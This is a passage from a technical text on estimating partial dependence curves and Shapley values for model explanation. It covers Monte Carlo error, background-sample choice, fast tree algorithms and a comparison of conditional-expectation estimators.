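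The purposes Chen and colleagues distinguish are also broader than the questions people ask. An auditor may want to know whether a model reads the race field or whether its scores differ by race, and these questions call for different value functions. The table gives a suitable choice for some concrete questions.

| Question | Value function | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant: which entries on my form moved my score away from the average? | Marginal | Describes edits to the form, not changes in the applicant's life |
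| Applicant: what happens to my score if I pay off a loan? | Causal, comparing the prediction before and after the change | Needs a causal graph; the Shapley value itself measures distance from the average |
| Auditor: does the model use the race field? | Marginal, for many people | Effects can cancel, so ICE curves are a useful check |
| Auditor: do scores differ by race, even if the model never sees it? | Conditional, with race as the only known feature | Shows a difference but not its cause |
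| Auditor: could someone have altered the model off the data to hide its use of race? | Manifold-restricted | Depends on the chosen region |
| Geneticist: which genes should the laboratory test first? | Conditional, or marginal with an elastic net | Genes that are only correlated with a cause can also rank high |
| Geneticist: how much credit do genes deserve if they also affect disease stage? | Asymmetric or edge-based | The assumed direction largely determines the answer |
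| Debugger: which input field produced this absurd prediction? | Baseline, with a similar input that works normally | The answer changes with the reference input |

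## Monte Carlo estimation of marginal expectations

The marginal expectation averages over the distribution of the absent features, which nobody knows exactly. An analyst who has chosen it must estimate it from a table of data. The rows that supply the absent values form the *background sample*, and the average over them is a *Monte Carlo estimate*:

$$\hat F(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr).$$

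Each term combines the known values $x_S$ with one background row's values for all the absent features, so averaging over $n$ rows takes $n$ model calls. A PD curve needs one average at every grid point, so 100 grid points and 1,000 rows require 100,000 calls. The grid points can be evenly spaced or follow the feature's distribution (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023, *iPDP*).

Computing Shapley values requires one average for every coalition of features. With ten features and 100 background rows, explaining a single prediction takes about 102,000 model calls. With 20 features, it takes more than 100 million. These calculations must be repeated for each person whose prediction is explained, whereas a PD curve is computed once for the whole data set.

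Even a PD curve takes too much computation if the model changes with each new data point, as in some systems that learn from a stream of sensor readings, so Muschalik and colleagues keep a running average at each grid point. When a new row arrives, they multiply the old average by $1-\alpha$ and add $\alpha$ times the prediction for the new row, which takes one model call per grid point. A small $\alpha$ makes the curve steadier but slower to reflect a change in the model. If the model and the data distribution stay the same, $\alpha = 0.02$ eventually gives the same precision as an ordinary average over 99 rows.

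### How many rows are enough

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the predictions across the population once the known features are fixed. If the background rows are independent draws from that population, the variance of their average is

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat F(x_S)\bigr) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many rows.

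In the running example, fixing $x_1 = 1$ turns the model into $1 + 3x_2$. Since $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 3 across rows, and 100 rows give a standard error of 0.3. The true height of the PD curve at this point is 1, so about 95% of samples of this size give an estimate between 0.4 and 1.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 900 rows.

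The errors at different grid points are correlated because every point uses the same rows. If $x_2$ happens to average 0.2 in the background sample instead of 0, the estimated curve is $0.4 + 1.2x_1$ instead of $x_1$, which is too high at $x_1 = 0$ and too steep.

An analyst who cares only about the shape of the curve can remove part of this error by centring the ICE curves, which means subtracting from each curve its own average over $x_1$. For a row with $x_2 = a$, the ICE curve $2a + (1+a)x_1$ becomes $(1+a)x_1$. At $x_1 = 1$ the centred curves have a standard deviation of only 1, so 100 rows now give a standard error of 0.1. Without the product term in the model, every centred ICE curve is $x_1$, so even a single row gives zero error. Variation among centred ICE curves always comes from interactions with the plotted feature.

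Centring makes the estimate less precise at some points on the curve. With 100 rows, the standard error at $x_1$ is $|x_1 + 2|/10$ before centring and $|x_1|/10$ afterwards, so centring increases it when $x_1 < -1$. At $x_1 = -2$, every row gives the same prediction, so the uncentred estimate is exact. The centred estimate has a standard error of 0.2 there because it subtracts the curve's average, which is itself estimated.

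### Errors that more rows do not remove

The formula $\sigma^2/n$ describes how far the estimate is likely to be from the fitted model's own PD curve. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, distinguish that curve from the PD curve of the true function, which an analyst might want when using the model to learn about the world. The true function's curve is harder to estimate because the model may be wrong, and averaging over more rows removes only the Monte Carlo error. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, makes the same distinction in proving the consistency of an index based on the variance of the PD curve. The proof separately assumes that the model approaches the true function as the training data grow.

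Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, work out the full error for both PD and ALE curves. Write $f^*$ for the true function, $\mathrm{PD}^*$ for its PD curve and $\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}$ for the estimate from a fitted model $f$, which varies with the training data. At any fixed value of the plotted feature, the mean squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}} - \mathrm{PD}^*)^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}}] - \mathrm{PD}^*\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\widehat{\mathrm{PD}} \mid f]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{PD}} \mid f)\bigr].$$

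The first term is the squared bias, which has two sources, so there are four components in all.

| Component | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | Models of this type err in the same direction on average | A better type of model |
| Estimation bias | The background rows also trained the model, so the two are not independent | Rows held out from training |
| Model variance | Another training sample would have produced another model | More training data, or averaging several models |
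| Estimation variance | The background sample is finite | More background rows |

Averaging over held-out rows removes the estimation bias for PD curves, but it leaves fewer rows for training and for the average. Some researchers and software packages use held-out rows and others use training rows, usually without a stated reason.

Heiß and colleagues simulated data from three known functions to find out which matters more. The first was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with normal features and a correlation of 0.9 between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The second was Friedman1, a standard test function, with seven independent features. The third was a physics formula for wave interference. Each setting also included two features with no effect. The samples had 1,250 or 10,000 data points.

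They fitted two kinds of model, boosted trees (with the XGBoost software) and a generalized additive model, which here added up smooth curves for single features and smooth surfaces for pairs. Each came in a well-tuned version and in one deliberately set to overfit. They then computed PD and ALE curves in three ways:

- *Training data*: fit the model to all the data and average over the same rows.
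- *Validation data*: fit the model to 80% of the data and average over the other 20%.
- *Cross-validation*: split the data into five parts, fit a model to four of them, compute the curve on the fifth, repeat this for each part and average the five curves.

They repeated everything 30 times with new data and compared the centred curves with those of the true function. The table gives the mean squared errors for $x_1$ in the first setting, with well-tuned models and 1,250 data points.

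| Curve and model | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, additive model | 0.0051 | 0.0089 | 0.0053 |
| PD, boosted trees | 0.2807 | 0.3008 | 0.2950 |
| ALE, additive model | 0.0022 | 0.0148 | 0.0103 |
| ALE, boosted trees | 0.0162 | 0.0471 | 0.0315 |

Training data gave the smallest error in every row, and reusing them caused little of the feared bias. With 10,000 data points, the bias of the boosted trees' PD curve was 0.414 on training data, 0.420 on validation data and 0.422 with cross-validation. Heiß and colleagues conclude that using training data is safe in practice, although they tested only two kinds of model and a few features.

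The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of rows. The PD curve of the boosted trees had an error of 0.30 on validation data, of which 0.29 was squared bias. The estimation variance was only 0.0004 with 250 rows in the average, so unlimited background rows would have lowered the error by about 0.1%. With eight times as much data for both training and averaging, the error was still 0.18. The cause is probably extrapolation, since at a correlation of 0.9 the PD curve depends heavily on combinations of feature values that were absent from the training data.

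For the boosted trees, Heiß and colleagues also separated the two kinds of variance. They kept each model fixed, drew 30 new background samples and measured how much the curve varied. These are the results for $x_1$ in the Friedman1 setting with 1,250 data points.

| Curve and model | Kind of variance | Training data | Validation data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PD, well tuned | Model | 0.0209 | 0.0241 | 0.0182 |
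| | Estimation | 0.0008 | 0.0039 | 0.0008 |
| PD, overfitted | Model | 0.0833 | 0.0974 | 0.0432 |
| | Estimation | 0.0029 | 0.0146 | 0.0028 |
| ALE, well tuned | Model | 0.0229 | 0.0200 | 0.0147 |
| | Estimation | 0.0108 | 0.0737 | 0.0152 |
| ALE, overfitted | Model | 0.4286 | 1.5201 | 0.0846 |
| | Estimation | 0.5962 | 3.1399 | 0.5727 |

The estimation variance of the PD curves is five times as large with 250 validation rows as with 1,250 training rows, as the formula $\sigma^2/n$ implies. However, model variance is larger than estimation variance in every PD row. Cross-validation halves model variance for the overfitted trees because it averages five different models.

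That advantage depends on what is being estimated. The average of five curves can be closer to the true function than any single curve, but it doesn't describe any one of the five models, let alone the model a bank has deployed. An auditor of the deployed model should average over as many suitable rows as possible without changing the model.

ALE curves, which add up average changes in prediction over short intervals, need more data because each average uses only the rows in its own interval. If $K$ intervals hold equal numbers of rows, each average uses $n/K$ rows, and its variance shrinks in proportion to $K/n$ instead of $1/n$. Here the grid had about 100 intervals, so 250 validation rows gave two or three per interval, and on average about eight intervals would have been empty. Empty intervals also introduce a bias. Cross-validation doesn't remove this bias, because each of its five curves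 also uses 250 rows.

In a further test without any fitted model, Heiß and colleagues varied the sample size from 10 to a million. The error of the PD curves fell roughly as $1/n$ for a feature with an interaction and was negligible for one without. The ALE error for the feature without an interaction dropped sharply once the number of rows reached the number of intervals.

Whether ALE or PD is more accurate depends on the setting. The features in the Friedman1 setting are independent, so both curves have the same target. For the overfitted trees in that setting, the variance on validation data was 4.66 for ALE and 0.11 for PD. In the setting with a correlation of 0.9, the overfitted additive model with 10,000 data points had a validation error of 0.0017 for ALE and 0.22 for PD. ALE is less accurate when intervals contain few rows, and PD is less accurate when the model extrapolates badly.

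### Two layers of sampling in Shapley values

The survey by Chen and colleagues treats removing features and summing over coalitions as separate problems. Estimating marginal Shapley values usually involves sampling for both.

With 30 features there are about a billion coalitions, so an algorithm has to evaluate only a subset of them. One approach averages each feature's contributions over randomly chosen feature orders. Kernel SHAP instead samples coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

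*CUBE* (2025) lists refinements that include sampling separately for each coalition size and sampling in pairs. A simple way to pair samples is to follow each random feature order with its reverse. Any other feature $j$ comes before $i$ in exactly one of the two orders, so $i$ receives their joint effect in only that order, and averaging the two gives $i$ its half share. If no joint effect involves more than two features, a single pair of orders therefore gives the exact Shapley values.

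The second layer of sampling is the choice of background rows. Merrick and Taly use the fact that a marginal Shapley value is an average of baseline Shapley values, one for each background row. The spread of these values gives a standard error without extra model calls, and their method can also include the uncertainty from sampling coalitions.

At the point $(1, 1)$ in the running example, a background row $(a, b)$ gives $x_1$ a baseline Shapley value of

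$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(3 - 3a + b - ab).$$

This averages 1.1 over the population and has a standard deviation of 1.31, so 100 rows give a standard error of 0.13. For $x_2$, whose value averages 2.1, the standard error is 0.22. If each background sample had only ten rows, $x_1$ would rank above $x_2$ in about 4% of them.

These errors remain although the calculation covers all four coalitions. With more features, an algorithm would draw $m$ random orders and typically use the same $n$ background rows for all of them. Applied to $x_1$ in the running example, that procedure has a variance of roughly

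$$\frac{1.71}{n} + \frac{0.81}{m},$$

apart from a small term that shrinks with the product $nm$. With 100 rows, going from 10 to 1,000 orders lowers the standard error from 0.32 to 0.13, and a million orders would still leave it at 0.13. More orders bring the estimate closer to the Shapley value for those 100 rows, which may not be the value for the population. Only more rows, or a fresh row for every order, can reduce the rest.

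Shapley values satisfy the Efficiency axiom even when the background sample is poor, so checking the axiom does not reveal the problem. Suppose both features average 0.2 in the sample instead of 0, while their product still averages 0.8. The Shapley values become 0.9 and 1.7 instead of 1.1 and 2.1, but they still add up exactly to the prediction minus the average prediction in the sample, $4 - 1.4 = 2.6$.

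### Choosing the background sample

The official tutorials for the SHAP software often use 100 background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how much explanations computed with 100 rows change from run to run. In one example, a neural network predicts with high confidence that a loan applicant is a bad risk. In the first run, the three most important features are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, with the same model and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history.

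These comparisons covered four data sets, with five kinds of model and five background samples for each. Simple distances between the lists of Shapley values were often small even when the top features changed. On the larger data sets, drawing a new background sample generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did, while on the smaller ones retraining generally changed them more. Explanations were sometimes unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

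Hwang and colleagues warn that they could not always control the sampling of coalitions, so not all of this variation comes from the background. For Kernel SHAP, the warning mainly concerns the credit data in the example, which have 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, far above the limit of 1,024 they set. The other three data sets have eight or ten features, so the program could evaluate every coalition, and any difference between runs on the same model comes from the background.

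Using many more rows takes much more computation. One reported configuration explained 9,000 predictions with 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions, which required about 920 million model calls and took roughly 24 hours on a graphics processor. Choosing the rows better may take less computation. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) replace random selection with *kernel thinning*, an algorithm that looks for a small set of rows whose distribution resembles that of the full data. It measures the resemblance by averaging each of a family of smooth functions over the small set and over the full data, and finding the largest gap between the two averages. They prove that the error in a marginal expectation is at most this gap times a constant that depends on the size of the model's outputs.

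In their main experiment, Baniecki and colleagues explained neural networks on five data sets of 1,235 to 20,442 rows. They reduced the $n$ rows to about $\sqrt n$, either by thinning or by random sampling, repeated this 33 times and compared the results with explanations based on far more data. Thinning lowered the average error by 20 to 45% relative to random sampling, across two estimators of Shapley values and two of SAGE, the global version based on prediction error. For Kernel SHAP on a credit data set, for example, the error fell from 23 to 14 in their scaled units. The results also varied about half as much between repetitions.

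The error of random sampling is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so cutting it by 40% would take about 2.8 times as many rows. This agrees with the reported finding that thinning often needs only a half to a third of the model calls for the same accuracy. Thinning 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Kernel SHAP then needed 30 minutes for 9,000 predictions, about a sixtieth of the time without compression. In additional tests on 30 data sets with boosted trees, thinning also improved PD and ALE curves every time.

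Hwang and colleagues found less benefit from thinning. In their results, it can reduce differences in the size of the Shapley values but leaves the rankings about as unstable as random sampling does. The two results are compatible, because two features with nearly equal Shapley values can still swap ranks when the error is 40% smaller. Thinning is worth using because it takes little computation, but a ranking still needs standard errors.

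Another common shortcut is to group the rows with K-means and use the centre of each group, weighted by the group's size. Hwang and colleagues found that this gives similar explanations from run to run, but that they can differ sharply from those based on all the training data. In the running example, a single group gives a background that is always close to the point of means $(0, 0)$. The Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are then always close to 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1.1 and 2.1, because averaging the rows removes the correlation between the features.

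### Exact averages for tree models

For models made of decision trees, an algorithm can average over a large background sample without running the model on every combined row. Each rectangle $j$ of a tree, called a leaf, has a constant prediction $c_j$. A combined row lands in a leaf only if its known and its absent features both fall within the leaf's limits. The Monte Carlo estimate for one tree is therefore

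$$\hat F(x_S) = \sum_j c_j \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_S \text{ fits leaf } j] \cdot (\text{share of background rows whose } \bar S \text{ features fit leaf } j).$$

The shares don't depend on whose prediction is being explained, so FastPD, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues, computes them once, stores them at the leaves and looks them up for each new person. The work then grows with the number of background rows plus the number of people, not with their product. For a model with several trees, FastPD adds up the results from each tree.

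Liu and colleagues timed several methods on a model with 20 trees and seven features, using the same data points as background rows and as the rows whose predictions were explained.

| Method | 1,000 data points | 8,000 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | 217 s | 13,722 s |
| TreeSHAP, marginal version | 4.9 s | 295 s |
| FastPD | under 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent version | 0.02 s | 0.09 s |

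The first three methods estimate the same quantity. FastPD also returns the PD function of every coalition, from which pure effects can be computed directly. Its memory use grows quickly with tree depth, so it suits the shallow trees usual in boosting.

Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, compute the Shapley values without the PD functions. They work out, for each combination of person, background row and leaf, which features must be known and which must be absent for the combined row to reach the leaf. Suppose a leaf with the value 4 requires age to be known and blood sugar to be absent. Age comes before blood sugar in half of the orderings, and in those it adds 4 and blood sugar then takes 4 away. The leaf therefore contributes +2 to the Shapley value of age and −2 to that of blood sugar. Their program explained 3 million predictions with 5 million background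 rows and 127 features in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor. The best earlier method took 44 minutes. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts the algorithm to deep trees.

The fastest method in the table, *path-dependent TreeSHAP*, uses no background sample. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) defines it as an algorithm that follows the person's value at splits on known features and takes both branches at splits on absent features, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that went down it. Friedman proposed the same weighted traversal in 2001 as a quick way to draw PD plots. The boosting packages XGBoost and LightGBM use path-dependent TreeSHAP for their Shapley values.

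However, the share at a split counts only the training rows that earlier splits sent there. For example, suppose two yes-or-no features are each "yes" for half of the population and agree for 90% of people. The model returns 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. One tree for this model splits on $x_1$ first, and another on $x_2$. The table shows the values for a person who has "yes" for both.

| | Marginal | Conditional | Tree that splits on $x_1$ first | Tree that splits on $x_2$ first |
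|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value when nothing is known | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value when $x_1$ is known | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Value when $x_2$ is known | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

In the first tree, if only $x_1$ is known, the next split contains only people with $x_1$ = "yes". Of these, 90% also have $x_2$ = "yes", so the result is the conditional value. If only $x_2$ is known, the first split still uses the shares of the whole population, so the result is the marginal value. Sarpong and Commey describe the path-dependent version as a conditional expectation along the tree's splits, but here the order of the splits determines which of the two averages it uses. The marginal and conditional Shapley values both divide the credit equally, while the path-dependent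 ones give the feature at the top of the tree more than six times as much as the other.

Liu and colleagues prove that such pairs of trees exist and that the path-dependent estimate can stay wrong however many rows there are. In simulations with two features and a correlation of 0.3, its error did not shrink as the sample grew. They also compared the importance of the leading effects on 96 real data sets, using FastPD with all the rows as the reference. The path-dependent results differed from the reference by more than 30% on 33 data sets, compared with 18 for FastPD with only 50 background rows and 9 for FastPD with 100.

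A small random background thus did better than the tree's stored counts, which require no extra computation but do not estimate a well-defined average when features are correlated. Liu and colleagues suggest computing the curves with 100 rows and again with 200 to see whether they agree. This check should be repeated for every curve of interest, since an interaction takes more rows to estimate than the effect of a feature that acts alone.

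### Shapley values from partial dependence functions

For other kinds of model, one can estimate the PD functions once and reuse them for every prediction. Gevaert and Saeys's PDD-SHAP uses PD functions to estimate the pure effects of single features and groups of up to $k$ features at every background row, where $k$ is chosen by the user. It then trains one small regression tree for each effect. To explain a prediction, it evaluates these trees, splits each effect equally among the features involved, and adds up each feature's shares, without calling the original model again.

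With ten features, 100 background rows and $k = 2$, there are 55 sets of features, and each takes 100 × 100 model calls, for a total of 550,000. Direct averaging over all coalitions would need about 102 million calls to explain 1,000 predictions.

For 1,000 predictions of California house prices, training and using PDD-SHAP with $k = 2$ took about a fortieth as long as the fastest existing method Gevaert and Saeys tried. The advantage shrinks with many features because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. On a data set about superconductors with roughly 80 features, training PDD-SHAP with pairs took longer than computing all 1,000 explanations with a method based on paired orders. After training, however, PDD-SHAP was about 500 times faster, so it would take less total time for larger numbers of predictions.

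The faster method adds two further errors, one from the small trees and one from leaving out the effects of larger groups. Gevaert and Saeys measured accuracy by agreement with another sampling method, which also used 100 background rows. Good agreement therefore shows that the shortcut reproduces ordinary estimates, but an unrepresentative background sample would distort both.

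## Estimating conditional expectations

To estimate a marginal expectation, an analyst can combine the known values with the absent features' values from any background row. Estimating a conditional expectation requires rows that share the known values, and a data set may contain few or none. For example, if no two applicants have exactly the same income, the analyst has to use applicants with similar incomes.

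The simplest way to estimate an M-plot's height at $x_1 = 1$ is to take the rows in a window around that value, set $x_1$ to exactly 1 in each and average the predictions. Apley calls this estimate crude and notes that analysts usually weight the rows more smoothly, but it shows the difficulty of having few rows near a given value. In the running example, about 48 of 1,000 rows have an $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1. Given $x_1 = 1$, the prediction $1 + 3x_2$ has a standard deviation of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the standard error of the average is about 0.26. The PD curve at the same point uses all 1,000 rows and has a standard error of 0.095.

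A wider window contains more rows, but they resemble the person less. The true height of the M-plot at this point is 3.4.

| Window around $x_1 = 1$ | Expected rows | Bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 48 | −0.01 | 0.260 | 0.26 |
| ±0.25 | 121 | −0.05 | 0.167 | 0.17 |
| ±0.5 | 242 | −0.19 | 0.123 | 0.23 |
| ±1 | 477 | −0.67 | 0.099 | 0.67 |
| All rows | 1,000 | −2.40 | 0.095 | 2.40 |

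The bias is negative because people below 1 outnumber those above it in every window. When the window includes all rows, the estimate is the marginal one, and its bias is the full difference between the two averages.

Matches become much rarer when several features are known. If three independent features all equal 1 and each has to match within 0.1, the expected number of matching rows among 1,000 is 0.11. Finding 48 would take more than 400,000 rows. Correlated features match together more often, but with ten features, 848 of the 1,024 coalitions contain at least four known features. If the window is so narrow that only the explained person matches, all features receive equal credit, as can happen with Sundararajan and Najmi's exact matching.

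Better estimators also use rows that do not match the known feature values. Some estimate the conditional distribution of the absent features, draw values from it and average the model's predictions. Others predict the model's output directly from the known features.

### Drawing from an estimated distribution

The original Kernel SHAP samples coalitions cleverly but assumes independent features when it computes their values. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept the first part and replaced the second with estimates of the conditional distribution. Given $K$ draws $z^{(k)}$ from such an estimate, the value of a coalition is

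$$\hat F(x_S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, z^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Their *Gaussian method* assumes that all features are jointly normal, so it needs only the means $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training data. Given the known values, the absent features are again normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{\bar S|S} = \mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{\bar S|S} = \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

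The first formula sets the mean of the absent features to the prediction of a linear regression on the known ones. The second subtracts the variance that the known features explain. With $x_1 = 1$ in the running example, they give a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

All 1,000 rows help to estimate the correlation, however far their $x_1$ is from 1. Ignoring the error from using a finite number of draws, the standard error at $x_1 = 1$ is 0.08, less than a third of the narrowest window's and slightly below the PD curve's. This precision depends on the normality assumption. For skewed features such as savings, the method can draw negative amounts.

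The *Gaussian copula* method relaxes the assumption. A copula describes how features depend on each other separately from the distribution of each one.

1. Replace each value by its percentile, and the percentile by the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
2. Draw the absent features with the Gaussian formulas on this scale.
3. Convert the draws back through the percentiles to the original units.

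For example, an income at the 84th percentile becomes 1 on the normal scale. If the correlation on that scale is 0.8, the draws for savings centre on 0.8, the 79th percentile of savings. The draws now stay within the observed range, but the method still assumes a normal pattern of dependence, so it would miss, for instance, that two features are closely related at low values and only loosely at high ones.

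The third method of Aas and colleagues refines the window. It measures how far each training row lies from the explained person on the known features, using the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the features' spread and correlations into account. A normal curve turns the distance into a weight $w_k$, and the estimate is the weighted average

$$\hat F(x_S) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, f\bigl(x_S, x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

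To save model calls, the sum covers only the rows with the largest weights, which together make up, say, 95% of the total weight. The width of the normal curve involves the same trade-off as the width of the window.

*Conditional inference trees* can handle categories such as marital status directly, unlike these three methods. For each coalition, the analyst fits a tree that predicts the absent features from the known ones, using significance tests to choose the splits. The person whose prediction is being explained falls into one leaf, and the method draws the absent values from the training rows in that leaf. The leaf is again a window, but the data determine its shape. Ten features require 1,022 trees, one for each of the 1,024 coalitions except the empty and the full one.

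A *generative model* can cover all coalitions at once. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few hidden numbers $z$ and reconstructs the row from them. They add a second encoder that receives only the known features and learns to produce the same distribution of hidden numbers as the first. The estimated conditional distribution is

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz,$$

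where $r$ is the second encoder and $p$ the decoder. To make a draw, the analyst samples $z$ from $r$ and then a row from $p$. Like all the methods so far, this one describes the data and does not depend on $f$, so one fit can serve several models trained on the same data.

### Regressing the prediction on the known features

The second approach rests on a property of squared error. For any constant $c$,

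$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid x_S\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid x_S\bigr) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid x_S] - c\bigr)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c$ is the conditional expectation. An analyst can therefore estimate the coalition's value by regressing the model's predictions on the features in $S$, provided the regression is flexible enough to fit the conditional expectation. In the running example, a parabola in $x_1$ recovers the M-plot exactly. The best straight line, $0.8 + 2.6x_1$, is correct at $x_1 = 1$ but gives 6.0 instead of 8.4 at $x_1 = 2$.

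This approach calls the model only once per training row and never on an artificial input, so the model's behaviour off the data manifold can't affect the result. But each new model needs a new set of regressions.

The analyst can fit one regression per coalition or a single regression for all of them. A single regression needs inputs of fixed length, so the analyst fills absent features with a placeholder, the *mask value*, and usually adds an indicator for each feature that shows whether it is absent. Every training row then appears once for each coalition. With eight features, 1,000 rows become 254,000, and with 16 features they become 65 million, so large problems require a random subset of them.

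Without mask indicators, the mask value must be chosen carefully. Frye and colleagues use −1, which never occurs in their data. Richman and Wüthrich instead take the mask values from a typical row for which the model's prediction almost equals the average prediction. They train their network on three copies of the data: complete rows, fully masked rows with the average prediction as the target, and rows in which each feature is masked with probability 1/2.

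In the running example, $(0, 0.4)$ would be a suitable mask, since the model returns 0.8 there. The network should then return 0.8 for this input whether both features are absent or have these values. The conflict remains when only one feature is absent. If $x_1 = 1$ is known, the input is $(1, 0.4)$, for which the network should return 3.4 if $x_2$ is absent and 2.2 if $x_2$ really is 0.4. Indicators remove this ambiguity. Richman and Wüthrich found the network harder to train with a remote mask value, although in theory a large enough network should handle it equally well.

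Frye and colleagues found that a single masked network was more accurate than their generative model on all four data sets. On the drug-use data, the masked network's mean squared error was 0.0441, close to the minimum of 0.0436. The generative model's error was 0.0536, about halfway between that minimum and the error of marginal imputation. The masked network also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

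In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) train an additive model that returns conditional Shapley values directly, without a separate step for the coalitions. The values can be trusted only as far as the additive model reproduces the black box, so they recommend comparing the two models' accuracy.

### A comparison of the methods

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared all these families in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. They simulated eight normal features whose correlation falls with distance, from $\rho$ for neighbours to $\rho^7$ for the first and last, with $\rho$ set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcomes ranged from a linear function to one with nonlinear terms and interactions. They fitted a model to 1,000 rows and explained 250 further predictions. Because they knew the distribution, they could compute the true conditional Shapley values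 and measure each method's average absolute error.

For a linear model with correlated features, separate linear regressions did best because the conditional expectation is also linear. When the model contained interactions, the Gaussian and copula methods were clearly the most accurate for correlated features. The generative methods generally came next at low and moderate correlations, but at $\rho = 0.9$ separate *projection pursuit regressions*, which sum smooth functions of weighted combinations of the features, were more accurate than the generative methods. Assuming independence worked well at $\rho = 0$ and was often the worst choice at high correlations.

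The Gaussian method did well partly because the simulated features were normally distributed. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with skewed features from a Burr distribution, a method that assumed that distribution performed best, the autoencoder generally came second, and the Gaussian method became less accurate.

The true values are unknown with real data, so Olsen and colleagues scored each method by the squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimated value of a coalition, averaged over people and coalitions. This score equals the method's own error plus a constant that is the same for every method. In the running example, the constant is 1.26, so a perfect estimator would score 1.26 and the marginal expectation 4.78. With real data the constant is unknown, so the score can only rank the methods.

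A low score also doesn't guarantee accurate Shapley values, and a high score can accompany accurate ones because errors can cancel. Suppose an analyst uses straight lines for both features in the running example. At $(2, 2)$, the values of $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ are both 2.4 too low, but the Shapley values are still correct at 4.4 and 4.8. At $(2, 1)$, only the value of $\{1\}$ is wrong, and the Shapley values become 3.8 and 1.4 instead of 5.0 and 0.2. Still, the score and the actual error ranked the methods similarly in the simulations.

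The table gives scores for some of the methods. The models being explained are a projection pursuit regression for the age of abalone, a regression on combinations of features for diabetes, a random forest for wine quality, and boosted trees for census income.

| Estimator | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming independence | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
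| Weighted rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Conditional inference trees | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
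| One masked neural network | 1.169 | 0.135 | 0.130 | 0.045 |

The independence assumption fits the abalone data very poorly, since the measurements all have pairwise correlations above 0.775. Another method scores 1.169, so at least 7.5 of the 8.679 scored under independence must come from the gap between the marginal and the conditional average. This gap counts as error only if the goal is to estimate the conditional average.

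No method is best in every case. Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method if its assumption about the data is nearly right, and otherwise a generative method or separate regressions of the same type as the explained model. The wine data support matching the regression type to the model. The explained model there is a random forest, whose predictions jump in steps, and separate random forests approximate them best.

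The methods differ widely in running time as well as accuracy. In one simulated setting, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes to explain 250 predictions. It averaged the model's output over 250 draws for each of 254 coalitions per prediction, which required almost 16 million calls to a slow model. The projection pursuit regressions took 99 seconds to train and explained all 250 predictions in half a second. Neural networks took between 7 and 14 hours, mostly to choose their settings. On the census data, the separate random forests took 98 days of processor time.

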